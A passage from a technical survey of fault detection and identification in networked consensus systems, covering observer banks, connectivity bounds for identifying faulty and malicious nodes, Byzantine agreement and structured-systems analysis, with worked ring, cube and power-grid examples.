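The difference between the two sides is the residual for hypothesis 2. For hypothesis 4, node 1 does the same with nodes 2 and 4 swapped. For hypothesis 3, it drops node 3's rule and checks only whether nodes 2 and 4 used the same value from node 3, so the residual is the difference between the two rebuilt values.

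In this example, the ring again starts at 0, 3, 6 and 3, and node 2 adds 0.9 to its value at every step. The values of node 3 rebuilt from node 4's messages are 6 and then 4. Node 3's rule also gives $(3+6+3)/3 = 4$, so residual 2 is zero. The values rebuilt from node 2's messages are 8.7 and then 6.7, but the rule gives $(3+8.7+3)/3 = 4.9$, so residual 4 is 1.8. Residual 3 is the difference between the two rebuilt values, which is 2.7 at both steps.

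The same calculation for each node gives the sizes of the residuals for a constant error of 0.9:

| Misbehaving node | Residual 2 | Residual 3 | Residual 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Node 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Node 4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0 |

Each row has its zero in a different column, so node 1 can identify the misbehaving node. The middle column, which compares the two routes, is not enough on its own because it is 2.7 for both node 2 and node 4. A node can still produce a second zero if it misbehaves from the first step of the record and cuts its error to exactly a third at each step, because node 1 does not know node 3's starting value.

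The table also shows that errors at node 3 are the hardest to detect. Suppose each value node 1 uses carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rebuilding a value multiplies a measurement by three, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 0.38 in residuals 2 and 4 and 0.45 in residual 3. An error of 0.9 at node 2 then moves the two residuals it affects by 6.0 and 4.8 standard deviations. The same error at node 3 moves its two residuals by only 2.4 standard deviations each, so a threshold of three standard deviations would miss it in most samples.

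### A residual where no full observer exists

Node 3's column of $B$ is $E = (0,0,1,0)^{\mathsf T}$, and node 1 does not receive node 3's value, so $CE = 0$. The rank condition therefore fails and no unknown-input observer exists for node 3, but residual 3 still works.

The rank condition applies to an observer that must estimate the whole current state. If node 3 may do anything, node 1 cannot determine node 3's current value until one step later, after nodes 2 and 4 have averaged it and reported. Identification does not need that value, because comparing the two routes uses only the difference $x_2 - x_4$, which node 3 cannot disturb. A residual for one suspect needs only some part of the state that this suspect cannot disturb and the other suspects can.

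*Bridging Centralized and Distributed Frameworks in Unknown Input Observer Design* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two classical existence conditions into a single geometric one. It collects all directions in which the unknown input can push the state, together with the directions of any hidden motions that do not decay. An observer can estimate the whole state if and only if the sensors register every direction in this collection. If the sensors miss some direction, an observer can still estimate the rest of the state. For node 3 in the ring, the collection contains a change in $x_3$ and an equal change in $x_2$ and $x_4$. Node 1 cannot detect the first, so it cannot estimate the full state, but it can still estimate $x_1$ and $x_2 - x_4$.

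Massoumnia and colleagues had already built their theory of identification around such partial estimates. For each fault, they find the smallest set of directions that a residual must exclude to be unaffected by that fault, which they call the fault's detection space. Their condition for identifying faults that occur one at a time is that no fault's direction lies in the detection space of another. Otherwise, any residual unaffected by the second fault is also unaffected by the first.

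The ring meets this condition. A residual unaffected by errors at node 3 must be insensitive to changes in $x_3$ and to equal changes in $x_2$ and $x_4$. An error at node 2 changes $x_2$ alone, which is not a combination of those changes, so the residual still responds to it. The detection spaces of nodes 2 and 4 each contain only that node's own value.

When faults can occur simultaneously, the residual for each fault must ignore all the others together. To do this, it has to disregard a certain space, and the fault's own direction must lie outside that space. In the ring, a residual that disregards nodes 3 and 4 together must also disregard $x_2$, so the dedicated bank fails.

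An equivalent test avoids geometry. Faults that occur one at a time are identifiable if, for every pair of suspect nodes, the system with their two errors as inputs is left-invertible. This means that, from a known starting state, different inputs always give different outputs. If the condition fails for some pair, an error in one node can produce exactly the same measurements as an error in the other, so no method of processing the measurements can tell them apart.

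Saberi, Stoorvogel and colleagues (2000), in *Fundamental problems in fault detection and identification*, likewise obtained weaker conditions than earlier work by assuming no particular structure for the residual generator. A failed rank condition therefore applies only to one type of observer and does not prove the node cannot be identified.

### One observer with several directions

A designer may want to replace the bank with a single observer whose residual moves in a different direction for each fault. The rank test of Jia and colleagues, which compares the first effects of the suspects' errors on the measurements, ruled out such an observer for all three suspects in the ring. But the first effects of any two suspects' errors are independent, so one observer can tell those two apart if node 1 can trust the third.

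The test assumes that the observer starts with a perfect estimate, and it does not require the observer to be stable. For example, in an observer that separates errors of nodes 2 and 4, the requirement on the directions fixes one eigenvalue at $\tfrac13$, which is node 3's weight on its own value. If the observer starts with a wrong value for node 3, its residual first moves as if nodes 2 and 4 had both failed, and this false signal then shrinks by a factor of three per step. If node 3's weight on its own value were greater than one, the false signal would grow, but the result of the rank test would not change.

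Cristofaro and Johansen (2013) state the same caveat in *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation*, which studies a ship with more thrusters than it needs to produce the required forces. Several combinations of thruster failures can therefore have the same effect on the ship's motion, which makes the failed thruster hard to identify. Their observers assign a fixed residual direction to selected failures, but the direction stays fixed only if the estimate was exact at the start or had settled before the failure.

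If any $k_0$ of the $m$ thrusters have independent effects, Cristofaro and Johansen's method identifies up to $k_0 - 1$ simultaneous failures with $\binom{m}{k_0}$ observers. For six thrusters and $k_0 = 3$, it uses 20 observers and identifies at most two failures. Because the ship has spare thrusters, the controller can also make groups of thrusters act in prescribed patterns without changing the total force on the ship, which helps the observers find the group that has lost power.

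### Faulty sensors leave a different pattern

A misbehaving node changes its real value, which its neighbours use in their averages, while a faulty sensor changes only what the observer reads. Suppose an outside observer reads nodes 1, 2 and 4 through sensors, and the sensor on node 2 reads 0.9 too high while all four nodes follow their rules. The three residuals now have sizes 0.3, 1.8 and 0.9.

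None of the residuals is zero, so none of the three hypotheses about a misbehaving node fits. Residual 2 is nonzero because it ignores node 2's rule but still uses its reading. To ignore a sensor fault, the observer has to use the rule and ignore the reading. It can rebuild node 2's value from node 1's update, as $w(t) = 3x_1(t+1) - x_1(t) - x_4(t)$, and check whether $w$ follows node 2's rule, with node 3's value taken from node 4's messages. This residual stays at zero when the sensor is faulty and equals 0.9 when node 2 itself adds 0.9.

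Noise can make this distinction harder to see. If the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, the observer does not detect the change in residual 2 and wrongly identifies node 2 as the failed node.

Massoumnia and colleagues bring sensor faults into the same theory by adding the sensor's error to the state. They let the error $\delta$ follow $\delta(t+1) = a\,\delta(t) + s(t)$, where $s$ is an unknown input. Since $s$ can take any value, this equation can produce any sensor error, so a faulty sensor can be treated as another misbehaving node. The designer should choose an $a$ that is not an eigenvalue of $A$, because otherwise the enlarged system may not be observable.

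### Banks in a power grid

Vehicles and generators have a position and a velocity, or a phase angle and a frequency, so each node needs two numbers instead of one. Shames and colleagues presented their method for such networks at a workshop in 2010, and a journal version followed in 2011. Each node $i$ has position $\xi_i$ and velocity $\zeta_i$, and in the first of two control laws they study it obeys

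$$\dot\xi_i = \zeta_i, \qquad m_i\,\dot\zeta_i = -d_i\,\zeta_i + \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(\xi_j - \xi_i).$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$. The constants $m_i$ and $d_i$ are its inertia and damping, so the network behaves like masses joined by springs, with friction. Each node measures only itself and its neighbours, and it runs one unknown-input observer for each neighbour. An error can enter a neighbour's position equation or its velocity equation. The theorems show which measurements are sufficient in a connected network:

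| Measurements | Error in the position equation | Error in the velocity equation |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Observer exists | Rank condition fails |
| Velocities only | Rank condition fails | Second condition fails |
| Both | Observer exists | Observer exists |

The first entry holds because, when all the measured positions stay at zero, the springs tie the remaining masses to fixed points and friction makes any hidden motion die out. In the middle row, a velocity error satisfies the rank condition, but velocity measurements alone cannot recover the positions. Shifting every position by the same distance changes no velocity, and the shift never fades.

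*Toward Secure and Reliable Networked Control Systems* (Teixeira, 2011) sets out the same theory at greater length and applies it to robot formations, where the other robots remove the faulty one. Under the second control law, in which nodes also respond to differences in velocity, an observer exists for either kind of error when a node measures its neighbours' positions and velocities.

A power grid fits the first law, with phase angle as position and frequency as velocity. An unexpected change in generation or consumption acts on the frequency equation, so both measurements are needed, according to the table. Shames and colleagues simulated a grid of nine buses, the junctions where generators, loads and lines meet. Bus 7 ran three observers because it had three neighbours, buses 5, 6 and 8. A fault occurred at bus 6 after two seconds, and the measurements contained noise. They report that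 bus 7 detected and identified the fault.

According to the paper's text, the residual for bus 6 became larger than the other two in this run. Under the paper's decision rule, it should have been the one that stayed small. The plot may label its residuals by a different convention, but as described, the run does not demonstrate the rule.

The simulation is also an easy test in other ways. It uses the grid layout and generator constants from a published test case, but the constants for the other buses were chosen for the study. It assumes that the observers know the power input at every bus. Each observer contains an 18-state model of the entire grid, even though it measures only its own neighbourhood. The paper lists smaller observers as future work.

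Identifying the failed bus requires measuring only phases, not frequencies as well. Shames and colleagues prove that no observer of their form can work with phases alone, but that observer has to estimate the whole state. To test whether bus 6 has failed, bus 7 can instead run a model of the other eight buses, with the measured phase of bus 6 as a known input. A power fault at bus 6 affects the other buses only through that phase, so the model still predicts them correctly, whereas a fault at bus 5 makes the predictions wrong. The springs and friction make any error in the starting estimate fade. The same step produced a residual for node 3 in the ring.

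All these residuals depend on an accurate model. Massoumnia and colleagues call their residual generator a finely tuned processor because it in effect inverts the system's dynamics, and small changes in the coefficients can upset that inversion. The residual that should identify the failed node by staying at zero then becomes nonzero too. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation Resilient to Network Model Uncertainties* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2014) extends the approach to networks whose models are uncertain.

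## How many misbehaving nodes can a network identify?

In the ring, node 1's bank of residuals finds a single misbehaving node unless that node misbehaves from the first recorded step and cuts its error to exactly a third each time. An accident is unlikely to produce that pattern, but a malicious node can choose it. The number of misbehaving nodes that an observer can cope with therefore depends on what those nodes can do, as well as on the connectivity $\kappa$. For almost all weights, every node that follows its rule can

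- detect misbehaviour by up to $\kappa-1$ nodes,
- identify up to $\kappa-1$ faulty nodes,
- identify up to $\lfloor(\kappa-1)/2\rfloor$ malicious nodes.

Put the other way round, identifying $k$ faulty nodes takes connectivity $k+1$, and identifying $k$ malicious nodes takes $2k+1$.

| Connectivity | Detects | Identifies, faulty | Identifies, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the ring) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
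| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A network's connectivity cannot exceed the smallest number of neighbours any node has, so every node needs at least seven neighbours for the network to identify three malicious nodes. Four neighbours per node can be enough to identify three faulty nodes.

The bound for malicious nodes first appeared in two 2008 conference papers. *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterative Strategies* (Sundaram and Hadjicostis, 2011) contains the full proof. Pasqualetti and colleagues rederived the bound with different tools and added the one for faulty nodes. "Almost all weights" means that exceptions exist, but an arbitrarily small random change to the weights avoids them with probability one.

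The identification bound for malicious nodes holds for every error they could choose. The bound for faulty nodes guarantees only that every set of $\kappa-1$ nodes has some errors that an observer can identify, so it is useful only if nobody is choosing the errors.

### Counting routes

Pirani and colleagues use a small network to explain the bound for malicious nodes. Node 1 wants to learn node 4's value and can receive it through node 2 or node 3. If node 2 passes on a false value, node 1 has two conflicting reports and cannot tell which is correct. With a third route, it could identify the false report.

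The same counting argument works for any number $k$ of malicious nodes. By Menger's theorem, a network of connectivity $2k+1$ has at least $2k+1$ separate routes between any two nodes. Since $k$ malicious nodes can corrupt at most $k$ of these routes, at least $k+1$ deliver the true value. With only $2k$ routes, the vote can tie. Detection needs only $k+1$ routes, because at least one is intact and its value differs from any false value on the others.

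An observer can identify $k$ faulty nodes with only $k+1$ routes because it can use messages from later rounds. Several explanations may fit one round of messages, but each also predicts the later ones. A false explanation keeps fitting only if the errors happen to match its predictions at every step.

In consensus, nodes average their neighbours' values instead of forwarding them, so the observer does not receive separate reports and has to work out the individual values from the averages. Sundaram and Hadjicostis show that when each node sends the same value to all its neighbours, averaging still tolerates as many malicious nodes as any other way of spreading the information.

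### An error on the ring that fits two culprits

The ring has connectivity 2, so according to the table, node 1 can detect one misbehaving node but cannot identify a malicious one. In one example, the nodes start at 0, 3, 6 and 3, and node 2 adds 1 to its value in the first update, 1/3 in the second, 1/9 in the third and so on. In a second example, node 3 starts at 9 instead of 6, node 2 follows its rule, and node 4 subtracts the same amounts from its own value.

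| Step | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 4 | Node 3, if node 2 misbehaves | Node 3, if node 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.22 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 3.44 | 3.56 |

The columns for nodes 1, 2 and 4 hold everything node 1 receives, and they are the same in both cases. Node 1 can detect that one of its neighbours is misbehaving, because the reports of nodes 2 and 4 imply different values for node 3. It can never identify which neighbour, however many observations it collects.

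The errors add up to $1+\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\dots=1.5$, which moves the mean of the four nodes by 0.375. The ring settles at 3.375 in both cases, but the correct mean was 3 if node 2 misbehaves and 3.75 if node 4 does, so node 1 cannot correct the result either.

No other kind of error at node 2 has this property. Let $\delta(t)$ be node 3's value in the second case minus its value in the first. Nodes 1, 2 and 4 have the same values in both cases, and node 3 follows its rule in both, so $\delta(t+1)=\delta(t)/3$. Node 2 follows its rule in the second case and still reports the same values, so its error in the first case must make up the difference, which gives $u_2(t)=\delta(t)/3$. The error must therefore shrink to a third of its size at every step, from the first recorded step on. A nonzero error at node 2 cannot be blamed on node 3 instead, because node 4 would then follow its rule in both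 cases, which forces $\delta(t)=0$ and $u_2(t)=0$.

Node 1 can therefore identify node 2 if node 2 follows its rule in the first recorded update and starts the same sequence later. The residual that tests node 4 jumps to 3 only when the error begins, then returns to zero, which is consistent with node 4 misbehaving. An observer that starts watching after the jump has no evidence that singles out node 2.

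Noise makes identification even harder. If node 2 multiplies its error by 0.4 instead of one third at each step, the residual for node 4 is 0.2 at the second step and then shrinks. The measurement noise assumed earlier for the bank gives this residual a standard deviation of 0.38, which would hide the difference.

This example seems to contradict the 2007 result that a connectivity of 2 is enough to identify one misbehaving node. Sundaram and Hadjicostis resolve the conflict by pointing out that the 2007 paper excluded errors that decay faster than a certain rate.

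Node 2 can start with any error $c$ in place of 1, which moves the agreed value by $0.375c$, but the false explanation then requires node 3 to have started $3c$ higher. If node 1 knows that starting values lie in a range of width $w$, it can identify node 2 whenever $3c$ exceeds $w$, so an unidentifiable error shifts the agreed value by at most $w/8$. On the ring, a false starting value can do twice as much damage, shifting the mean by up to $w/4$, and no node can detect it.

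Node 4 receives the values of nodes 1 and 3, which both include node 2's value in their averages, so it can identify node 2 as the misbehaving node. Reporting this to node 1 would not help, because node 4 could send the same report if it were the one misbehaving.

### Why no observer can do better

The ring example is a case of a general construction. Let $S$ be a smallest vertex cut, which has $\kappa$ nodes, and suppose the observer is on one side. Nodes on opposite sides never exchange messages directly, so the far side can influence the observer only through the cut. Let $x_3(t)$ be the values of the far-side nodes, $A_{33}$ the weights these nodes put on themselves and each other, and $A_{23}$ the weights the cut nodes put on the far-side nodes.

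**Detection.** Let every node start at zero except those on the far side, which start at some $x_3(0)\neq 0$. Let all $\kappa$ cut nodes misbehave with the errors $u_S(t)=-A_{23}\,x_3(t)$, which cancel whatever arrives from the far side. The cut and the observer's side then stay at zero, so the observer receives only zeros, as if the whole network were at rest. Because the equations are linear, adding this run to any other run does not change what the observer receives, so the errors stay hidden there too. Hence $\kappa$ misbehaving nodes can be undetectable, and no observer can guarantee to detect more than $\kappa-1$.

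On the ring, the cut consists of nodes 2 and 4. If node 3 starts at 9 and nodes 2 and 4 both subtract 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on at successive steps, node 1 receives the same values as in a healthy ring that started at 0, 3, 6 and 3. The nodes agree on 3, although the true mean is 3.75, and no residual changes.

**Identification of malicious nodes.** Now divide the cut into two parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of at most $\lceil\kappa/2\rceil$ nodes each. Let $a$ and $b$ be two possible starting states of the far side. Sundaram and Hadjicostis compare two cases:

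- The far side starts at $a$, and the nodes in $S_1$ misbehave with errors $u_{S_1}(t)=A_{S_1,3}\,A_{33}^{\,t}\,(b-a)$.
- The far side starts at $b$, and the nodes in $S_2$ misbehave with errors $u_{S_2}(t)=A_{S_2,3}\,A_{33}^{\,t}\,(a-b)$.

The blocks $A_{S_1,3}$ and $A_{S_2,3}$ hold the weights that each part of the cut puts on the far side. In both cases, the nodes of $S_1$ send the values they would send if the far side had started at $b$, and the nodes of $S_2$ send the values they would send if it had started at $a$. The observer receives the same record both times, with $k$ routes again tied against $k$ routes, so it cannot tell which part of the cut is misbehaving. On the ring, $S_1$ is node 2, $S_2$ is node 4, $a=6$, $b=9$, and all the weights are 1/3, which gives the errors in the table above.

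The nodes in $S_1$ can carry out the attack without knowing $a$, since they can choose any vector for $b-a$. Once they agree on that vector, each computes its own errors from the weights without further communication.

If the observer has to allow for $\kappa$ misbehaving nodes, it cannot identify any on the far side of the cut, because the $\kappa$ nodes in the cut could have sent it the same values whatever the far-side nodes did. On the ring, take the run in which node 3 stays at 6. Nodes 2 and 4 could produce the same record while node 3 follows its rule, by each adding 0, 0.67 and 0.89 in the first three updates and continuing accordingly. If node 1 assumes that only one node is misbehaving, it will name node 3. If nodes 2 and 4 are in fact colluding, node 1 has accused the only other node that follows its rule. The observer has to assume the limit $k$ on the number of misbehaving nodes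 because it cannot work it out from the values it receives, and a wrong limit can lead to a confident wrong answer.

A complete network, where every node receives messages from every other node, has no vertex cut, so none of these constructions applies. Every node receives all the starting values in the first round. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an observer can then identify up to $n-1$ misbehaving nodes.

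### Why enough connectivity is sufficient

Suppose two explanations, each with at most $k$ misbehaving nodes, fit the same record. Subtracting one from the other gives a run in which at most $2k$ nodes misbehave and the observer receives only zeros. If nothing happens anywhere in the network during that run, the two explanations are the same. They can differ only if something can happen in the network while the observer receives only zeros, which control engineers call zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an observer can identify every error of a set $K_1$ if and only if no allowed set $K_2$, acting together with $K_1$, has zero dynamics.

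It remains to show that $2k$ misbehaving nodes have no zero dynamics if the connectivity is at least $2k+1$. For any $2k$ suspects and one more node $v$, the Fan Lemma, a relative of Menger's theorem, gives $2k+1$ routes from these nodes to the observer and its neighbours, with no node on more than one route. Node $v$ therefore has a route that avoids every suspect, so the suspects cannot block its value. Each suspect also has its own route, so the suspects' errors cannot all cancel except by a coincidence in the weights. Sundaram and Hadjicostis turn this argument into a proof using theorems about systems whose non-zero coefficients are free parameters.

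For faulty nodes, Pasqualetti and colleagues apply the same tools to $\kappa-1$ misbehaving nodes and one other suspected node. These $\kappa$ nodes have $\kappa$ separate routes, which makes the system left-invertible for almost all weights, so identifiable errors exist.

The proof for malicious nodes also yields a procedure. It uses the stacked equation behind the parity relations, with everything that the observer has received in $Y$, no commands, and a set $K$ of misbehaving nodes:

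$$Y=\mathcal O\,x(0)+H_K\,U_K,$$

where $U_K$ holds the errors and $H_K$ their effect on the record. The observer goes through the sets of $k$ nodes and looks for one that can explain $Y$ with some starting state and some errors. The procedure works if, for every set $J$ of $2k$ nodes,

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,\mathcal O\;\;H_J\,]=n+\operatorname{rank} H_J .$$

This condition means that no errors at $2k$ nodes can have the same effect on the record as a change in the starting state. Any set consistent with the record then gives the correct $x(0)$, even if it is the wrong set. Sundaram and Hadjicostis prove that, with enough connectivity and almost any weights, the condition holds after at most $n$ steps.

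Identifying the misbehaving nodes takes longer than finding the starting values $x(0)$, because a recent error may not have reached the observer yet. After finding $x(0)$, the observer repeats the calculation with the record shifted by one step to obtain $x(1)$. The difference $x(1)-A\,x(0)$ contains the errors of the first update, and its non-zero entries show which nodes made them. With each further step of the record, the observer can identify the errors of one more update.

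### Six nodes, one of them malicious

Sundaram and Hadjicostis illustrate the procedure with a network of six nodes, which Pirani and colleagues also use in their survey. Node 1 has to calculate the sum of the squares of all starting values, although one node may be malicious. The weights are random integers, and the nodes update their values as follows:

| Node | Next value |
|---|---|
| 1 | $-3x_1+x_2-x_3+3x_4$ |
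| 2 | $x_1+2x_2-x_3+x_4+x_5$ |
| 3 | $x_3+2x_6$ |
| 4 | $4x_2+2x_4+2x_5+5x_6$ |
| 5 | $2x_2-x_5+5x_6$ |
| 6 | $x_3+3x_4-4x_5-4x_6$ |

No node's weights sum to one, so the nodes will never agree on a value. They don't need to, because node 1 only has to reconstruct the starting values. It receives the values of nodes 2, 3 and 4 directly. Nodes 5 and 6 each have three separate routes to node 1, which is enough to recover their starting values even if one node is malicious.

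The nodes start at 3, −1, 4, −4, 7 and 11. Node 4 adds −8 in the first update and −12 in the second. Node 1 receives the following values, along with its own:

| Step | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 26 | 49 |
| 2 | 43 | −134 | −222 |

Node 1 does not know $x_5(0)$ and $x_6(0)$. At step 1, node 2 reports that $x_5(0)$ is 7, and node 3 reports that $x_6(0)$ is 11. If both reports are correct, node 4 should have reported 57, but it reported 49. Errors by nodes 5 and 6 could not have reached node 1 yet, so the misbehaving node is 2, 3 or 4. Node 1 can work out what each of these possibilities implies and test it against the reports at step 2.

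| Suspect | Implied start of nodes 5 and 6 | Their implied values at step 1 | Values at step 1 from the trusted reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 | 3 and 11 | 50 and −64 | node 6 at −80 |
| Node 3 | 7 and 9.4 | 38 and −73.6 | node 5 at 46 |
| Node 4 | 7 and 11 | 46 and −80 | node 5 at 46, node 6 at −80 |

Only the hypothesis about node 4 fits. Node 1 now has all six starting values and calculates the correct sum of squares, 212. The paper reaches the same result by testing whether $Y$ is a linear combination of the columns of $\mathcal O$ and $H_K$.

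The bound applies to each observer separately. Node 2 can do the same calculation as node 1, since node 6, the only node it does not hear from, has three separate routes to it. Node 6 cannot, because nodes 4 and 5 separate it from nodes 1 and 2. It receives the same values over these three steps if nodes 1 and 2 start at 4 and −3 and node 5 misbehaves, adding 4 and then 6. Node 4 can continue its errors in such a way that node 6 never resolves the ambiguity. (The survey's version of this last case has some wrong labels.)

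### Eight nodes on a cube

Pasqualetti and colleagues simulate a network of eight nodes with randomly chosen consensus weights. The links form a cube, with nodes 1 to 4 at the corners of one face and each node $i$ of that face linked to node $i+4$ on the opposite face. The network's connectivity is 3, so a node can identify two faulty nodes or one malicious node.

In the simulation, nodes 3 and 7 add random errors, and node 1 is the observer. It receives the values of nodes 2, 4 and 5. One of its tests checks whether node 4 follows its update rule, allowing for any behavior by nodes 3 and 7. The values node 1 receives determine those of nodes 3, 6 and 8. Nodes 6 and 8 both include node 7's value in their averages, so node 1 can calculate that value in two ways and compare the results. The calculation does not use the update rules of nodes 3 and 7, so their errors do not affect it. If node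 4 had misbehaved, the two results would generally differ. In the simulation they agree, whatever the starting values, so node 1 concludes that node 4 is not misbehaving.

Node 1 cannot always identify two malicious nodes in this network. Removing nodes 2, 4, 6 and 8 disconnects nodes 1 and 5 from nodes 3 and 7. Following the construction in the proof, Pasqualetti and colleagues divide this cut in half and calculate errors for nodes 2 and 4 that node 1 cannot distinguish from errors of nodes 6 and 8.

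A smaller cut has a worse consequence, because node 1 can identify a well-behaved node as malicious. Nodes 2, 4 and 5 separate node 1 from all the others, so nodes 2 and 4 can together imitate a misbehaving node 5. If node 1 assumes at most one malicious node, which is the most that the bound allows, it rules out the pair and wrongly identifies node 5.

### Complete Identification and what it costs

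The simulation uses the Complete Identification algorithm of Pasqualetti and colleagues. Each observer knows all the weights and an upper limit $k$ on the number of misbehaving nodes, and proceeds as follows.

1. List every set of $k+1$ nodes that does not include the observer.
2. For each set, build one residual per member. The residual responds to that member's errors and ignores those of the other $k$ members.
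3. Update all the residuals after each exchange of messages.
4. Name a node as misbehaving if its residual is non-zero in every set to which it belongs.

The set containing an innocent node and all the misbehaving nodes always clears the innocent node. The misbehaving nodes don't affect its residual for that set, so the residual goes to zero. In the cube, the set of nodes 3, 4 and 7 clears node 4, and four similar sets clear nodes 2, 5, 6 and 8. The residuals of nodes 3 and 7 never go to zero. The residuals can be dead-beat, so identification takes a finite number of steps.

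The algorithm sends no extra messages, but the number of sets, $\binom{n-1}{k+1}$, grows quickly. Sundaram and Hadjicostis's search checks at most $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, because it looks for the misbehaving nodes directly, without adding another node to each set to test.

| Nodes | Misbehaving nodes allowed | Sets in Complete Identification | Sets in the search of Sundaram and Hadjicostis |
|---|---|---|---|
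| 8 | 2 | 35 | 28 |
| 100 | 1 | 4,851 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 156,849 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 3 | 3,764,376 | 161,700 |

The two columns measure different work. Complete Identification updates four residuals for each set after every message, about 15 million residuals in the last row, while the search tests each set against a stored record. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe the cost of Complete Identification as proportional to $\binom{n-1}{k}$, which would be 24 times too low for the last row.

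Detection takes much less computation than identification. A node needs only one filter, which estimates the state of the network and checks whether successive estimates obey the update rule. The filter does not identify the misbehaving nodes, and it can miss an error that dies out quickly because its own starting error takes time to fade.

Sundaram and Hadjicostis compare their search to decoding an error-correcting code. A code whose valid words differ from each other in at least $d$ places can detect $d-1$ errors and correct $\lfloor(d-1)/2\rfloor$. Replacing $d$ with $\kappa$ gives the bounds for detecting misbehaving nodes and for identifying malicious ones. Some codes can be decoded without trying every combination of errors, and Sundaram and Hadjicostis suggest that similar methods might speed up their search, but leave this open.

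Both methods also assume that each observer knows the weights of the entire network, or at least the matrix $\mathcal O$ derived from them. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, regard this knowledge and the computing load as the tradeoff for needing so little connectivity. Methods that rely on local knowledge need better-connected networks or achieve less.

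Identification also assumes that messages arrive within a fixed time and that measurements are exact. Without a time limit, an observer cannot distinguish a failed node from a slow one. If the measurements are noisy, no set of misbehaving nodes fits the record perfectly, and Sundaram and Hadjicostis leave open how to separate small errors from noise.

### When a node can send different values to different neighbours

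None of the bounds so far covers Byzantine nodes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied them in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem, for networks in which every node can reach every other directly. Dolev extended the analysis to other networks in the same year. As Pasqualetti and colleagues summarise his result, the nodes that follow their rules can always agree if and only if the number of Byzantine nodes, $k$, is less than half the connectivity and less than a third of all nodes, so $\kappa\ge 2k+1$ and $n\ge 3k+1$.

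Connectivity of $2k+1$ lets node $i$ reliably find out what node $j$ sent to it, but not what node $j$ sent to the others. With a single Byzantine node, the second condition adds nothing, because a network of connectivity 3 has at least four nodes. It starts to matter at $k=2$. Six nodes that are all linked to each other have connectivity 5, which is enough for two malicious nodes, but the second condition requires seven nodes.

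The reason is a tie between three groups. Suppose we divide the six nodes into pairs $P$, $Q$ and $R$, one of which may be Byzantine, and $P$ announces a value to the other two pairs.

- If $R$ is Byzantine, $P$ sends 0 to everyone, and $R$ tells $Q$ that it received 1. $Q$ has to accept 0, because $P$ is following its rule.
- If $P$ is Byzantine, it sends 0 to $Q$ and 1 to $R$, and $R$ truthfully tells $Q$ that it received 1. $Q$ gets the same messages as before and again accepts 0. By the same reasoning, $R$ accepts 1.

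In the second case, $Q$ and $R$ both follow their rules but end up with different values, and neither can tell which of the other two pairs is responsible. With at least $3k+1$ nodes, enough of them follow their rules for the others to establish what $P$ sent to most of the network. If $P$ has to broadcast, $Q$ and $R$ receive the same value, and $n$ no longer has to be at least $3k+1$.

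## What can be concluded from the wiring diagram alone?

The banks of observers described so far are built from the exact weights. An engineer often knows which nodes receive data from which, but has only rough values for the weights, or has not chosen them yet. For such cases, Lin introduced structured systems in 1974. A structured system is a family of systems with the same pattern of zero and non-zero coefficients, and a conclusion drawn from the pattern applies to the family as a whole. *Generic properties and control of linear structured systems* (Dion, Commault and van der Woude, 2003) surveys the early results, and *Structural Systems Theory* (Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito, 2020) covers the years since.

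### The network as a graph

Suppose the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ have $f$ entries that are not fixed at zero. Each choice of values for these entries is a point in $f$-dimensional space. In *Characterization of Generic Properties of Linear Structured Systems for Efficient Computations*, Commault, Dion and van der Woude call a property generic if it holds at every point except at the zeros of some polynomial in the entries that is not identically zero. These exceptions have measure zero, like a curve in a plane.

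The graph has a vertex for every state, every unknown input and every measurement. An arrow runs from one vertex to another if the first appears in the second's equation with a free coefficient. A linking is a set of paths from inputs to measurements that share no vertices, and its size is the number of paths.

For almost all coefficient values, the size of the largest linking equals the rank of the transfer matrix $T(z) = C(zI-A)^{-1}B$, which describes how an error at each node appears in each measurement when the network starts from zero. An engineer can therefore count disjoint paths to find how many errors have independent effects on the measurements.

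### Two nodes heard through relays

Nodes $a$ and $b$ each keep a constant value unless they misbehave. The observer receives only the value of a relay $m$, which updates at each step to a weighted sum of the values of $a$ and $b$.

An error of 1 at $a$ changes $m$'s report by $w_{ma}$, the weight $m$ puts on $a$. An error of $w_{ma}/w_{mb}$ at $b$ changes it by the same amount. Both paths run through $m$, so the largest linking has size 1 and the observer cannot tell the two errors apart, whatever the weights are. Observing other nodes that $a$ and $b$ affect only through $m$ would not help.

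Now add a second relay $n$ that also listens to both nodes. If errors shift the values of $a$ and $b$ by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the two reports change by

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta m\\ \Delta n\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}w_{ma}&w_{mb}\\ w_{na}&w_{nb}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\alpha\\ \beta\end{bmatrix},$$

and the observer can solve for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ unless the determinant $w_{ma}w_{nb}-w_{mb}w_{na}$ is zero. There are two linkings of size 2. One pairs $a\to m$ with $b\to n$ and the other pairs $a\to n$ with $b\to m$. Each contributes one product to the determinant, so the errors are separable unless the two products happen to be equal.

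If all four weights are 0.5, an error of +1 at $a$ and one of −1 at $b$ cancel at both relays, and an error at $a$ alone looks the same as an equal error at $b$. If $m$'s weight on $a$ is 0.4 instead, the errors +1 and −1 change $m$'s report by $0.4-0.5=-0.1$. The observer can then tell errors at $a$ from errors at $b$ in principle, but the change is a tenth the size of each error.

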